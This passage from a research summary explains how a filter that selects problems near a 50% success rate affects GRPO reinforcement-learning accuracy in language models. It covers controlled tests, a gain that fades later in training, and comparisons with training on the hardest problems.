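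Accuracy tended to improve in settings where the model was failing most of the problems on offer, which were not the settings with the largest rise in mixed groups. If the average chance of success is 40%, the problems nearest one half are easier than average, and the filter replaces groups in which every attempt fails. If the average is 70%, the filter picks harder problems and replaces groups in which every attempt succeeds. This also produces more mixed groups, but it did not tend to raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues noticed this pattern in their early results and then wrote down predictions for six new tests, five of which came out as expected.

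In two of those tests, they kept the model and the problems the same and changed only the filter's target, from a 50% chance of success to 25%. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on one model and 1.0 lower on the other, which eliminated the gain. This is good evidence that the choice of difficulty caused the gain.

The filter mostly sped up early progress. On one model, its lead shrank from 2.6 points early in training to 0.8 at the end of the budget. On the other, the lead was indistinguishable from zero after twice the usual budget, and doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO worked just as well as the filter. The second model improved at every difficulty level of the test, so practising borderline problems helped it generally, without favouring problems of the same difficulty.

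These results give little support to training on the hardest problems alone. Ding and Ye's Sudoku models learned a lot about easier puzzles from the hardest ones, but they trained on worked examples, which provide a correct solution however weak the model is. In the *Cog-DRIFT* experiments, where GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, training on problems with 64 failed attempts lowered both models' average scores.

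Timing may explain why Heckel and colleagues succeeded by giving hard problems extra weight, which seems to contradict the filter's results. Their method's advantage appeared late, once the model had learned most of the puzzles, while the filter's advantage came early and faded. Training on easier problems may help more while the model fails most of what it tries, and training on the remaining hard ones may help more once it has mastered the rest. The tasks and models also differ, so timing is only one possible explanation. Running both methods on the same model, and tracking pass rates separately for problems that started out easy and hard, would test it.
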